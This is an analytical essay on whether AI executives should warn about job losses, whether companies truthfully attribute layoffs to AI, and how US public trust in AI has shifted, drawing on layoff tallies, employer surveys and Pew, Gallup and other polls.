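Amodei set out the opposite case in June 2026. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. AI moves much faster than that, so someone has to wake the tree early. As an argument about jobs, the essay comes to this:

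1. There is "a decent possibility" that AI will cause large and lasting job losses whatever companies do to avoid it.
2. The measures that would protect people take years to set up, and some work only if they start before the losses do.
3. Governments and employers will not start while AI looks to them like an ordinary product, and its makers can see sooner than others where it is heading.
4. If large job losses find the country unprepared, workers will suffer far more than companies would from being unpopular.

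Conclusion: the makers of AI should warn people plainly and accept the loss of goodwill.

The need to start early is the best-supported part of this view. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed giving every American an investment account. These accounts need years to grow, so they have to begin before any disruption shows. States would also have to replace outdated unemployment insurance systems in advance, because they cannot do it in the month that claims double. Many still use old computer systems that could not handle the volume of claims during the pandemic and took months to pay out emergency extensions.

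The argument also doesn't require mass unemployment to be likely. Homeowners insure against fires they don't expect, and a one-in-five chance of 10 percent unemployment would be reason enough to repair the claims system. Anthropic's own head of economics found that AI has not yet raised unemployment, but this does little to weaken the argument, because a warning has to come before the harm. However, listeners can't tell an early warning from a false one until years later, and each year without mass unemployment makes them less inclined to listen.

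In a post on X in August, which Ma (2026) describes in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Amodei also made the bolder claim that being honest about the risks loses a company no more public credibility than playing them down, and "may in fact be better". The moral argument for candour would still hold if he turned out to be wrong, just as a doctor should tell a patient about a serious illness even if the patient then likes the doctor less.

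Amodei shares Huang's view that badly worded warnings do harm. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) blamed sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for provoking an inevitable backlash with language that recalled religion or science fiction. In the June essay, however, Amodei "completely" rejects the idea that the remedy is "better marketing", arguing that people worry because the risks are real. The essay describes public concern as "democratic accountability working as it should", so long as it leads to solutions and not to "formless anger and violence".

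The best objection is that a warning can mislead the people it should help. In *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026), Huang argued that such forecasts can create shortages of critical workers. Someone who heard Hinton in 2016 and gave up on radiology prepared for the wrong future, and patients now wait longer for their scans. Amodei's answer is that his full message includes the qualifications. In The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026), he said that every interview covered possible remedies and that the January essay spent five pages on the difference between tasks and jobs, but that three-second clips on social media dropped all of it. That is a fair complaint about social media, but it weakens the case for candour, because a warning prepares people only if they hear what to do, and by his account most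 of them hear only the clip.

Employers who know their own plans have a stronger basis for discussing them than for forecasting the whole economy. Standard Chartered's operations staff in Hong Kong needed to know what the bank was going to do and when, and the bank was able to tell them.

### Whether the warnings are sales pitches

Critics of this candour say the warnings also raise money. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that a warning about its power helps to sell it, "intentional or not". Serazio was writing about the fear that AI might kill everyone, but the reasoning carries over to jobs. The technology writer Om Malik argued similarly on om.co (2026) that start-ups in general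 describe what they have in the largest possible terms because investors put a price on that description, and it also brings meetings with governments.

People who advise executives disagree about why executives warn that AI will replace workers. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive quoted by Axios, thought the warnings were partly fundraising, partly self-justification, partly a bid for attention and "probably a little part ego". Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives regard the warnings as expressing real concern.

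The timing of Amodei's forecasts reveals little about his motive, because critics have used a coming share sale to explain both his alarming and his reassuring statements. In August, Ma observed that Amodei had toned down his forecasts of job losses, and that Altman had also changed tone, as both companies prepared to sell shares to the public. *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October a US senator accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

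Proposals that would hurt the speaker's own business are better evidence of sincerity. Amodei had already suggested a tax on AI revenue in 2025, and the June essay calls for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for giving the government power to block their release. A firm interested only in advertising would be unlikely to ask for these. Opponents answer that heavy regulation protects large companies from small rivals. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic had backed policies that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage, so the two sides disagree about which companies regulation would hurt.

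The charge of self-interest also applies to the optimists. Nvidia sells the chips that fill data centres, and a public that fears AI less will object less to building them. Executives' public statements can lean one way even when they are sincere. Investors give the most money to founders who believe most firmly that AI will change everything, so the people who end up running large AI companies will tend to hold beliefs that suit their investors. It is therefore reasonable to give less weight to what executives say about AI and jobs, though their forecasts may still be right.

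### The case for conduct over words

Many critics of the industry think that the argument over messages misses the point. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, accused executives of trying to fix with publicity what they had caused by their behaviour. The argument has four premises:

1. People distrusted large companies, and technology companies in particular, long before they heard of generative AI.
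2. A firm that adopts AI can use it to cut staff or to do more with the staff it has, so job cuts are a decision for which people can hold it responsible.
3. So far, people have mostly seen firms cut jobs, press employees to use AI and add AI features that few customers wanted.
4. When a cheerful message conflicts with what people see, they conclude that the speaker is trying to deceive them.

Conclusion: a change of message without a change of conduct will fail, and may make the distrust worse.

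Amodei agrees with much of this. In his August post, partly reproduced by Willison (2026), he calls the public's hostility "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades, and says most people would find an advertisement about curing cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. Anthropic's policy framework says firms can use AI to produce the same output with fewer people or more output with the same number. It urges them to decide in advance what to do with the time AI frees up instead of cutting jobs by default.

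Diehl, in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, wrote that earlier technology companies had squandered the public's benefit of the doubt, and gave Theranos and WeWork as examples of bold claims that hid wrongdoing. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* agreed with Amodei that AI has a crisis of trust, and said the reason is that AI can't be trusted.

Others complain about what companies offer people now. The journalist Sarah Perez, in a TechCrunch article that Expat Indo's *AI Crisis of Trust* reposted, pointed out that the industry could have promised better pay and a shorter working week, but people hear about losing their jobs instead. Ojha, in *AI has a PR problem*, described a growing sense that a few companies are imposing AI on the public and selling it as inevitable. Willison also quoted the journalist Nilay Patel, who thinks executives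 misunderstand what people want because "the people do not yearn for automation." Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected to bosses who order everyone to use AI, arguing that no one learns to use a tool well when forced to.

The labour view focuses on the workers who lose out. Slashdot's *Has an AI Backlash Begun?* quoted a Wired passage in which Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, described an "ambient animosity" towards AI systems. Wired traced the growth of the backlash among creative workers to the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike and judged that the public now sided with the workers affected. Unite's attack on Barclays in October 2026 was also about the bank's conduct, and the bank's careful wording did not soften it.

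Even Huang's complaints are partly about companies' conduct. CTV News quoted him as saying that, for many chief executives, linking AI to job losses is "just too lazy", and asking how workers could already be losing jobs to something that had "just arrived". Crosman (2026), in *'It's lazy:' BMO's Milchanowski on AI-related layoffs*, reported a similar view from the Canadian bank BMO's chief AI and data officer. Huang seems to be accusing these chief executives of AI washing. If so, a more hopeful message from Nvidia would not solve the problem, because other companies would go on blaming AI for layoffs.

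The strongest objection is that the public rarely sees what companies do, as opposed to what they say. Most people have not lost a job to AI and don't know what happens inside Standard Chartered or Block. They know what the companies announced and how reporters covered it. Standard Chartered's experience in May suggests that wording can even outweigh conduct. By Bill Winters's account, the bank had treated its Hong Kong staff much as critics ask, but hardly anyone noticed because of the phrase "lower-value human capital".

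Critics can answer that the phrase did so much harm because people already believed that banks thought this way, and that a better phrase would not have saved any of the more than 7,000 jobs. Both points are reasonable, but the first is hard to test. If prior suspicion explains both why a bad phrase hurts and why a good one doesn't help, almost any reaction will seem to confirm it. To make the claim testable, its supporters have to say what good conduct would look like and predict that trust would rise where companies practised it. The cancer part of Amodei's promise does not quite do this. A cure would show that AI companies keep their word, but an insurance clerk whose department is about to shrink could be glad of it and still have no reason to trust the insurer.

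### What would tell the three views apart

Huang's and Amodei's positions depend on whether the forecasts are true. If AI is going to eliminate a large share of office jobs, the restraint Huang favors would leave workers uninformed, and his position fails. Otherwise, Amodei has frightened people needlessly. The case against corporate conduct depends less on the forecasts, because critics can object to how a firm treats its staff whether or not AI caused the cuts.

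The three camps also disagree about how listeners treat bad news from an interested party. Advocates of restraint expect people to believe the warning and turn away from the product. Amodei expects them to give the speaker some credit for honesty. The critics expect them to fit whatever they hear into an opinion they already hold.

| | If restraint is right | If candour is right | If conduct matters most |
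|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | Trust falls after prominent statements, mostly among people who heard them, and recovers when executives soften their tone | Worry about jobs rises, but executives who warn keep at least as much trust as those who reassure | Distrust began before replacement talk, follows what companies do, and persists when the tone softens |
| Experiments | Reading that AI will replace staff lowers trust, and a hopeful text raises it | A warning raises support for preparation without lowering trust in the speaker | New wording changes little, while a promise of retraining or shared gains changes a lot |
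| History | Disputes over machines were worst where employers boasted of replacing people | Workers who had early notice adapted better or won better terms | Disputes eased when employers shared the gains, whatever they had said before |
| Politics | Voters turn against AI itself and want to stop or slow it | Voters ask for help for people who lose work | Voters and unions want a say in how employers use AI and a share of the profits |

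Many technology executives stopped predicting mass job losses in 2026, but this change is a poor test of how such talk affects public opinion. Employers kept citing AI for layoffs through the summer, so lasting distrust could come from those layoffs or from people's memory of the earlier warnings. Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret. Axios called fear of AI largely an American phenomenon, and Americans have heard a great deal of talk about replacing workers, but they also differ from people in China in how much they trust companies and the state.

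Experiments are the fairest test of whether words matter, but they test the critics' view less fairly. Researchers can describe a company's good conduct to participants but cannot have them experience it. A promise of retraining in a survey is still only words, and the critics argue that people have stopped believing what companies say.

Part of the political disagreement is about values, which evidence cannot settle. Baker, for example, blames Amodei's warnings for hostility to data centres, while Amodei, in his June essay, describes that hostility as an outlet for wider economic fears that governments ought to address. Both could accept the same figures on local opposition. Keary praised the "intellectual honesty" of American chief executives as a possible substitute for government rules, and Axios noted that this honesty could backfire if the warnings led voters to demand regulation. Amodei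 wants binding rules, so for him that demand would mean the warnings had worked.

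## Whether the companies' claims about AI and job cuts are true

Many analysts believe that employers often exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, a practice called AI washing, and several kinds of evidence support them. Other evidence suggests that AI is still reducing employment, mostly because companies are hiring fewer people, which they don't have to announce.

### The charge of AI washing

Forrester, a technology research company, applies the term to firms that cut staff to save money and attribute the cuts to AI they have not yet installed. According to Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, many companies that announced AI layoffs had no tested application ready to do the work. Forrester analyst J. P. Gownder estimated that nine in ten companies that announced AI layoffs had no working AI, as IBTimes UK reported in *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*. Companies don't publish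 the records needed to confirm this estimate.

TechIntelPro reported that 69 percent of human resources leaders surveyed by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, said employers use AI to justify wider changes. In the same survey, economic conditions and restructuring accounted for 74 percent of workforce reductions, and 23 percent of AI layoffs were based on general assumptions about the technology, without detailed analysis of the roles.

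Few large companies had built AI deeply into their operations when employers began attributing more job cuts to it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that 5.7 percent of firms used AI to perform tasks within their business processes in 2025, up from 1 percent in 2022. Technology companies accounted for two-thirds of this adoption in 2025. The claim that AI caused job cuts is therefore more believable from a software company than from a food manufacturer.

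### How Challenger counts AI job cuts

Most news reports of AI layoffs rely on a monthly tally by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Challenger counts the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives, with AI listed as a separate reason since 2023. CME Group (2026) advises caution, partly because the tally doesn't separate cuts due soon from cuts due later. For example, Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Challenger can count such a plan long before anyone loses a job.

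AI accounted for about 4.5 percent of the job cuts announced in 2025. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) put the share at about 24 percent for the first seven months of 2026. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) reported that the share for the year had fallen to 21 percent by the end of November. The August to October row below is the difference between Challenger's published totals.

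| Period | Cuts citing AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| August to October 2026 | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

AI's share of job cuts rose partly because the total fell. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) attributed 293,753 of the cuts announced by November 2025 to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and another 20,976 to the loss of federal funding that followed. Without those cuts, AI's share for the period would have been 6.4 percent. But employers also cited AI for 2.6 times as many cuts as a year earlier.

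The monthly figures swing too widely to show how fast AI is spreading. The share of job cuts attributed to AI rose from 7 percent in January 2026 to 40 percent in May, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reported that employers cited AI for more than sixteen times as many cuts in November as in October. Offices did not speed up their adoption of AI that much in a month. A few large employers can sharply raise a month's total, and in November they were mostly outside the technology industry. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that consumer products makers and insurers were now "tying AI and automation to long-term plans". Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record.

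Challenger counts job cuts by the reasons employers give and doesn't visit workplaces to check whether AI now does the work. Its count can therefore include layoffs that a company made to save money but attributed to AI, or miss cases where a company replaced people with AI and called it restructuring.

### Four other measures

US law requires larger employers to notify the government before a mass layoff, in what is known as a WARN notice. Since March 2025, New York's labour department has asked employers who file one whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick the box for yes are then asked to name the technology. The National Law Review reported that more than 160 companies had filed notices in a little over a year and that none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation.

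That result is hard to reconcile with Challenger's count, since "contributed" is a low threshold and employers were citing AI for tens of thousands of cuts nationally over much the same period. New York is only one state, so some of the companies that cited AI will have had nothing to file there. But a count of zero is still suspicious, because even Forrester thinks some AI layoffs are genuine, and automation is a broader category than AI. A few filers probably left the box blank when they should have ticked it. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Investors don't reward a company for ticking it, and officials may ask questions. Several other governments have since adopted or proposed stricter disclosure rules.

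Economists have also surveyed executives, whose answers don't affect their firms' share prices. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 90 percent of the executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years.

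The four-country survey is weaker evidence against the AI explanation than it seems, because it counts firms, and most firms are small. If ninety of a hundred firms reported no change, the headline figure would be the same whether the other ten had made large cuts or trivial ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces while smaller ones expected modest gains. The companies whose layoffs make the news are large. The four-country survey also ended before the spring of 2026, when companies began attributing many more job cuts to AI.

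Laid-off workers rarely blame AI. In an early 2026 Gallup survey, described by James and Pendell in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, people who were unemployed because of a layoff gave the main reason for it in their own words. Only 1 percent named AI or automation. Most cited restructuring, cost-cutting or the removal of their role. Gallup cautioned that AI may have influenced those decisions without anyone telling the workers. Jim Harter, Gallup's chief workplace scientist, expected more of them to blame AI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*.

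Gallup's 1 percent and Challenger's much larger share don't necessarily conflict, as commentators often assume, because they are shares of different things. Challenger covers announced cuts, most of them at sizeable employers. US employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people in March 2026, most of them without an announcement. At that rate, the 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI over eleven months would be less than 1 percent of all layoffs. Even if every attribution were honest, a survey of laid-off workers would find very few who had lost their jobs to AI.

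The Gallup data contain a stronger hint of AI's influence. Technology workers who used AI less than once a month were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more. Employers may be choosing whom to lay off partly by who uses AI, which would be consistent with Shopify's rule on performance reviews. Alternatively, people who seldom use AI may do the kinds of work that companies were cutting anyway.

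Another survey gives a higher figure. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned YouGov to ask 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 3 percent said yes. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon 2026) presents this as evidence that losses have been small. But 3 percent of American workers is several million people, and Challenger has counted only 214,218 AI cuts since 2023. Either most job losses to AI go unannounced, or a fair number of respondents guessed at why they lost their jobs. With so few saying yes, a small number of mistaken answers would change the result a great deal. Because the survey covered only employed people, it also missed anyone who lost a job to AI and hasn't found another.

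### Regret and rehiring

Forrester is the usual source for the claim that companies regret replacing people with AI. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* quoted its figure of 55 percent. The same percentage appeared earlier in Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), a survey of 1,163 business leaders, and Forrester may have taken it from there. In Orgvue's survey, 39 percent of leaders had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55 percent of that group, or about one in five of all the leaders surveyed, admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies. The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* shortened the finding to "55% of employers regret", which makes it sound much more common. Leaders who admitted to wrong decisions may also still think it was right to cut jobs, but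 that the company dismissed the wrong people.

Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast that companies would quietly reverse half of their AI-attributed layoffs, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. Later surveys show that some reversal has happened, though they disagree about how much:

- Nearly 20 percent of US workers replaced by AI have received an invitation to come back, according to Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*.
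- Orgvue found that 32 percent of organisations that cut jobs in the hope of AI savings had rehired staff.
- Careerminds polled 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs, and about two-thirds of the organisations with AI-led cuts had already refilled at least a quarter of the roles, as Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reported.

The share of organisations that rehire will usually be higher than the share of workers who are rehired, because an organisation that refills one post in a hundred counts as having rehired. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects that by 2029 employers will have rehired 30 percent of the people they replaced, which would mean that most of the cuts last.

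A company that rehires after replacing workers with AI overestimated the technology, but it may have been honest about why it cut jobs. Klarna's chief executive seems to have believed in the AI assistant and then found that customer service got worse. Forrester complains that executives lay people off "for the future promise of AI", which is a real motive based on a bad forecast. The charge of AI washing fits better when the work goes to cheaper people. Forrester's example is the Amazon shops that let customers leave without going through a till. Shoppers thought the system was automated, but it relied heavily on remote workers in India.

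### Why Block and Amazon changed their explanations

Companies often change their stated reasons for job cuts. When Block laid off more than 900 people in March 2025, Jack Dorsey told staff the aim was not to replace them with AI. Eleven months later, he attributed a far larger cut, two-fifths of the staff, to AI. AI tools improved considerably in between, especially for writing software, so he may really have changed his mind. But Block was also in the middle of a long restructuring and needed to explain the cut.

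Executives have reasons to attribute job cuts to AI rather than to other causes. Saying that the company hired too many people admits a mistake by management, and saying that sales are weaker than hoped lowers investors' expectations of future profit. An AI explanation presents the same cuts as evidence of good management and suggests that the savings will last, because the company won't need to hire again when business picks up. It also makes the cuts seem inevitable, which spares the executive some of the blame.

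The jump of more than 20 percent in Block's shares gave executives at other companies a strong reason to mention AI in their next layoff announcements. But it doesn't prove that investors rewarded the AI explanation, because Block published quarterly results at the same time, and cutting 40 percent of staff saves a great deal of money whatever the reason. To isolate the effect of the AI explanation, a researcher would have to compare many similar cuts, some of which employers attributed to AI and some of which they didn't.

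Amazon, unlike Block, moved away from the AI explanation. When it announced 14,000 layoffs in October 2025, its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, told staff that this generation of AI was the most transformative technology since the internet. Within days, Andy Jassy played down AI's part in the cuts. Amazon had less to gain from the AI explanation than Block did, because it was under no pressure to explain a lagging reorganisation and it employs a very large number of people who might reasonably ask whether they were next.

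The Amazon case also shows that Challenger's annual count could change substantially depending on how it classifies one company's announcement. The 14,000 jobs equal about a quarter of all the cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in 2025. If companies like Amazon have begun to play down AI because the subject is unpopular, Challenger's recent figures may be too low. Etsy and Microsoft both chose their words in 2026 to avoid saying that AI had replaced anyone.

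### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns hiring. Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 claims clerks, of whom 12 percent retire or take other jobs each year. It buys software that speeds up the work and fills only half of the vacancies. After three years it has about 830 clerks. Because it has dismissed nobody, the lost jobs don't appear in WARN notices, Challenger's tally or surveys of laid-off workers. About 170 people, most of them probably young, have missed out on jobs without knowing it.

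In a four-country survey summarized in the US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 percent over the next three years, with about two-thirds of the reduction coming from less hiring. US executives expected a cut of 1.2 percent, while US employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

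*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, uses payroll records to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with occupations in which it can do few. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the others. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not fall. The researchers controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a bad year at a few large employers can't account for the gap. A correction after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 might explain part of it, if companies had hired unusually many junior programmers then.

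The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios wrote in *1m+ missing jobs*, its article on the report, that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people companies never hired, and suggests AI as a possible cause.

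AI probably can't explain most of that. White-collar employment began to fall in the spring of 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT appeared, when hardly any large companies used AI for much of their work. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom better explain the early decline. AI is a more plausible cause of the weakness since 2025, but nobody has yet divided the 1.5 million among these causes. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse.

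The low unemployment rate, 4.1 percent in October 2026, does little to rule out a drop in hiring. It leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and Dixon noted that the workforce was shrinking. A graduate who takes a job in a shop after a year of failed applications also counts as employed. The evidence suggests that companies overstate AI's part in the layoffs they announce, and that AI's effect on the jobs they never advertise gets too little attention.

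### When staff and investors see through the claim

Remaining employees can judge a claim that AI has replaced their colleagues better than anyone outside the company, because they take over the work the software can't do. If six people leave a team of ten and the promised software can't handle refunds, the other four have to. Forrester found that some companies met visible resistance from staff and sceptical questions from investors once it became clear that the technology fell short of the claims. Hong reported that people whose employers have asked them back are demanding better pay, job security and openness about AI, which is sensible given that the earlier explanation turned out to be wrong.

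Staff who know that a company's claim about AI is false will probably distrust their employer more, but not fear the technology more, since they know how little it can do. Outsiders who believe the claim get the impression that AI can do the work of thousands of people, which can raise their fears about jobs. There is little direct evidence of these effects. Fortune (2025) reported that employees' reviews on the job site Glassdoor increasingly described executives with words such as "misaligned" or "hypocritical" after 2024, but the reviews covered repeated layoffs in general, and most were not about AI.

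A company with listed shares also takes a legal risk if it falsely attributes job cuts to AI. US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that matter to them. Investors who sue must show that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on it and that they lost money as a result. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had overstated their use of AI. Those cases concerned the firms' services, not their layoffs, but a company that says AI has replaced a department is making a similar kind of claim.

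Proving that a layoff claim was false would be difficult. A jump in the share price after the announcement is good evidence that investors cared about it, but plaintiffs would still need internal records showing that the AI didn't work or that managers had decided on the cuts for other reasons. US law also protects many forecasts if the company attaches proper warnings, so "AI will let us run with smaller teams" is legally much safer than "AI now does this work". New York's layoff notice form could help plaintiffs. If a company tells shareholders that AI made 500 jobs unnecessary but leaves the form's automation box blank for the same layoffs, they could cite the inconsistency.

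## Whether trust in AI fell as the talk of job losses grew

The boldest forecasts of job losses from AI came in 2025, and employers blamed AI for far more job cuts in 2026 than in the year before. If this talk made Americans warier of AI, surveys that repeat the same question should show wariness growing mainly from 2025 onwards. Answers to questions about jobs roughly fit that pattern. But most of the growth in wariness of AI in general came two years earlier, and trust in companies changed little except among young adults.

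The table gives percentages of US adults, except in the last row, which covers workers only. Dashes mark years without a comparable figure.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Same question, ages 18 to 29 (Pew) | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Same question, ages 50 to 64 (Pew) | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
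| AI will mean fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew) | – | – | – | 64 | – | 71 |
| AI will reduce US jobs over 10 years (Gallup) | – | – | 75 | 75 | 73 | 79 |
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | – | – | under 27 | under 27 | 31 | 27 |
| Worry that technology will make own job obsolete (Gallup) | 15 | – | 22 | – | 20 | 27 |

### Concern about AI in general

Pew Research Center asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned grew by 15 percentage points between 2021 and June 2026, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Fourteen of those points came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, in the months after ChatGPT appeared. The share has since stayed between 50 and 52 percent, and changes that small could be sampling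 error.

Pew worded the question differently in 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they were (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The change in wording can't explain the jump, because the figure moved by only one point between 2021 and 2022.

So the forecasts of 2025 did not create Americans' general unease about AI, because Jassy's memo and Amodei's interview came two years after most of the change. The sensational warnings of 2023 and 2024 were largely about AI escaping control or wiping people out. If advocates of restraint blame those warnings for the unease, that supports a claim about alarming talk in general, not about talk of replacing workers. Their better argument is that Pew's question has only three answers, so someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is badly frightened now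 would choose the same one both times.

Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023 partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56 to 47 percent. Pew ran its 2025 survey in June, within weeks of Amodei's interview and Jassy's memo, so young adults' concern had probably been growing for some time before either one.

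Pew's results by age are also a rough test of whether expecting job losses makes people more concerned about AI overall. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points in two years, and concern rose by 16. Among those aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69 to 72 percent, while concern fell by nine points. Among people over 65, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by five points and concern did not change. People can evidently come to expect more job losses without becoming more concerned about AI, perhaps because some older adults expect to retire before their own jobs are affected, or have started using a chatbot and like it.

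### Expectations about jobs

The timing of changes in opinion about jobs fits the talk of job losses better. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share expecting AI to reduce US employment was 75 percent before 2025, 73 percent in 2025 and 79 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac University reported a steeper rise of 14 points in the eleven months to March 2026. Most of that rise was matched by falls in the share predicting more jobs, from 13 to 7 percent, and the share predicting little difference, from 24 to 18 percent.

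Online polls by YouGov offer some evidence of when this change happened. In February 2026, YouGov found that 63 percent of Americans expected fewer jobs, a share that had not changed significantly since September 2025. Amazon announced its 14,000 layoffs between those two polls. If both pollsters are right, the rise that Quinnipiac measured happened either before September 2025, when Amodei and Jassy had just spoken, or after mid-February 2026, around the time of Block's layoffs. Either date would fit the view that executives' statements change expectations. But the inference is weak, because Quinnipiac telephones random numbers while YouGov questions people who have signed up to its panel, and the two word their questions differently.

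People's fears for their own jobs changed later than their expectations for the country. In August 2023, 22 percent of US workers told Gallup they worried that technology would soon make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than in 2021. Axios' *New office lingo* (2023) quoted Gallup's Lydia Saad, who called the arrival of ChatGPT "the obvious catalyst". The share was 20 percent in 2025 and did not rise again until 2026, when it reached 27 percent (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

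Gallup usually asks this question in August. By August 2025 the warning of a white-collar bloodbath was more than two months old, yet fewer workers feared for their jobs than in 2023. The increase came during the following year, when Amazon and Block cut staff and employers began citing AI for a quarter of announced job cuts. Workers may have dismissed the forecasts and started to worry once companies linked actual layoffs to AI. That would be sensible, since a layoff at a similar firm is better evidence of a payroll clerk's own risk than a forecast for the whole economy. The AI tools that people used at work also improved a great deal over the same year, which is another explanation that polls can't rule out.

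By October 2026, Americans had come to expect AI to bring growth without jobs. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reported a survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. The survey combined six statements about AI into an index from 0 to 100, and the public scored 42, which is slightly negative. Executives who boast of doing more with fewer people describe the same future, and many listeners seem to believe them about both the output and the jobs.

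### Trust in companies

Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 percent in 2025 to 27 percent in 2026, which Gallup did not consider a large decline. The earlier results are harder to explain by what executives said. Trust was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2026, and it rose for two years while Klarna was boasting about its AI assistant. Either few Americans heard the boast or those who did were not bothered by it.

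Other measures hardly moved. Pew's measure of confidence in companies stayed level between 2024 and 2026, while the share expecting job losses rose by seven points. Quinnipiac found that trust in the information AI produces was largely unchanged between 2025 and 2026. It also found that 76 percent of Americans thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI, about the same as a year earlier.

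Adults under 30 are the exception. Between 2025 and 2026, their trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. The share expecting fewer jobs rose 13 points, to 75 percent. People starting careers have the most to lose from a hiring freeze, so in this group bad expectations about jobs may well damage trust. Among those aged 45 to 59, the share expecting fewer jobs also rose, by nine points to 84 percent. But the fall in trust among all adults is too small to allow for much of a collapse outside the youngest group, which suggests that expecting job losses does not always destroy trust.

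People seem to have accepted the idea that AI companies want to replace workers. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) gave respondents a list of possible reasons AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities chose replacing human workers and gaining power for themselves, while smaller majorities chose scientific advances and making everyday tasks easier. CBS and YouGov interviewed people from 13 to 15 May, so this suspicion was already widespread days before Winters's remark about "lower-value human capital". The poll has no earlier figure for comparison, and asking people to pick reasons from a list tends to produce more agreement than asking them to name reasons unprompted.

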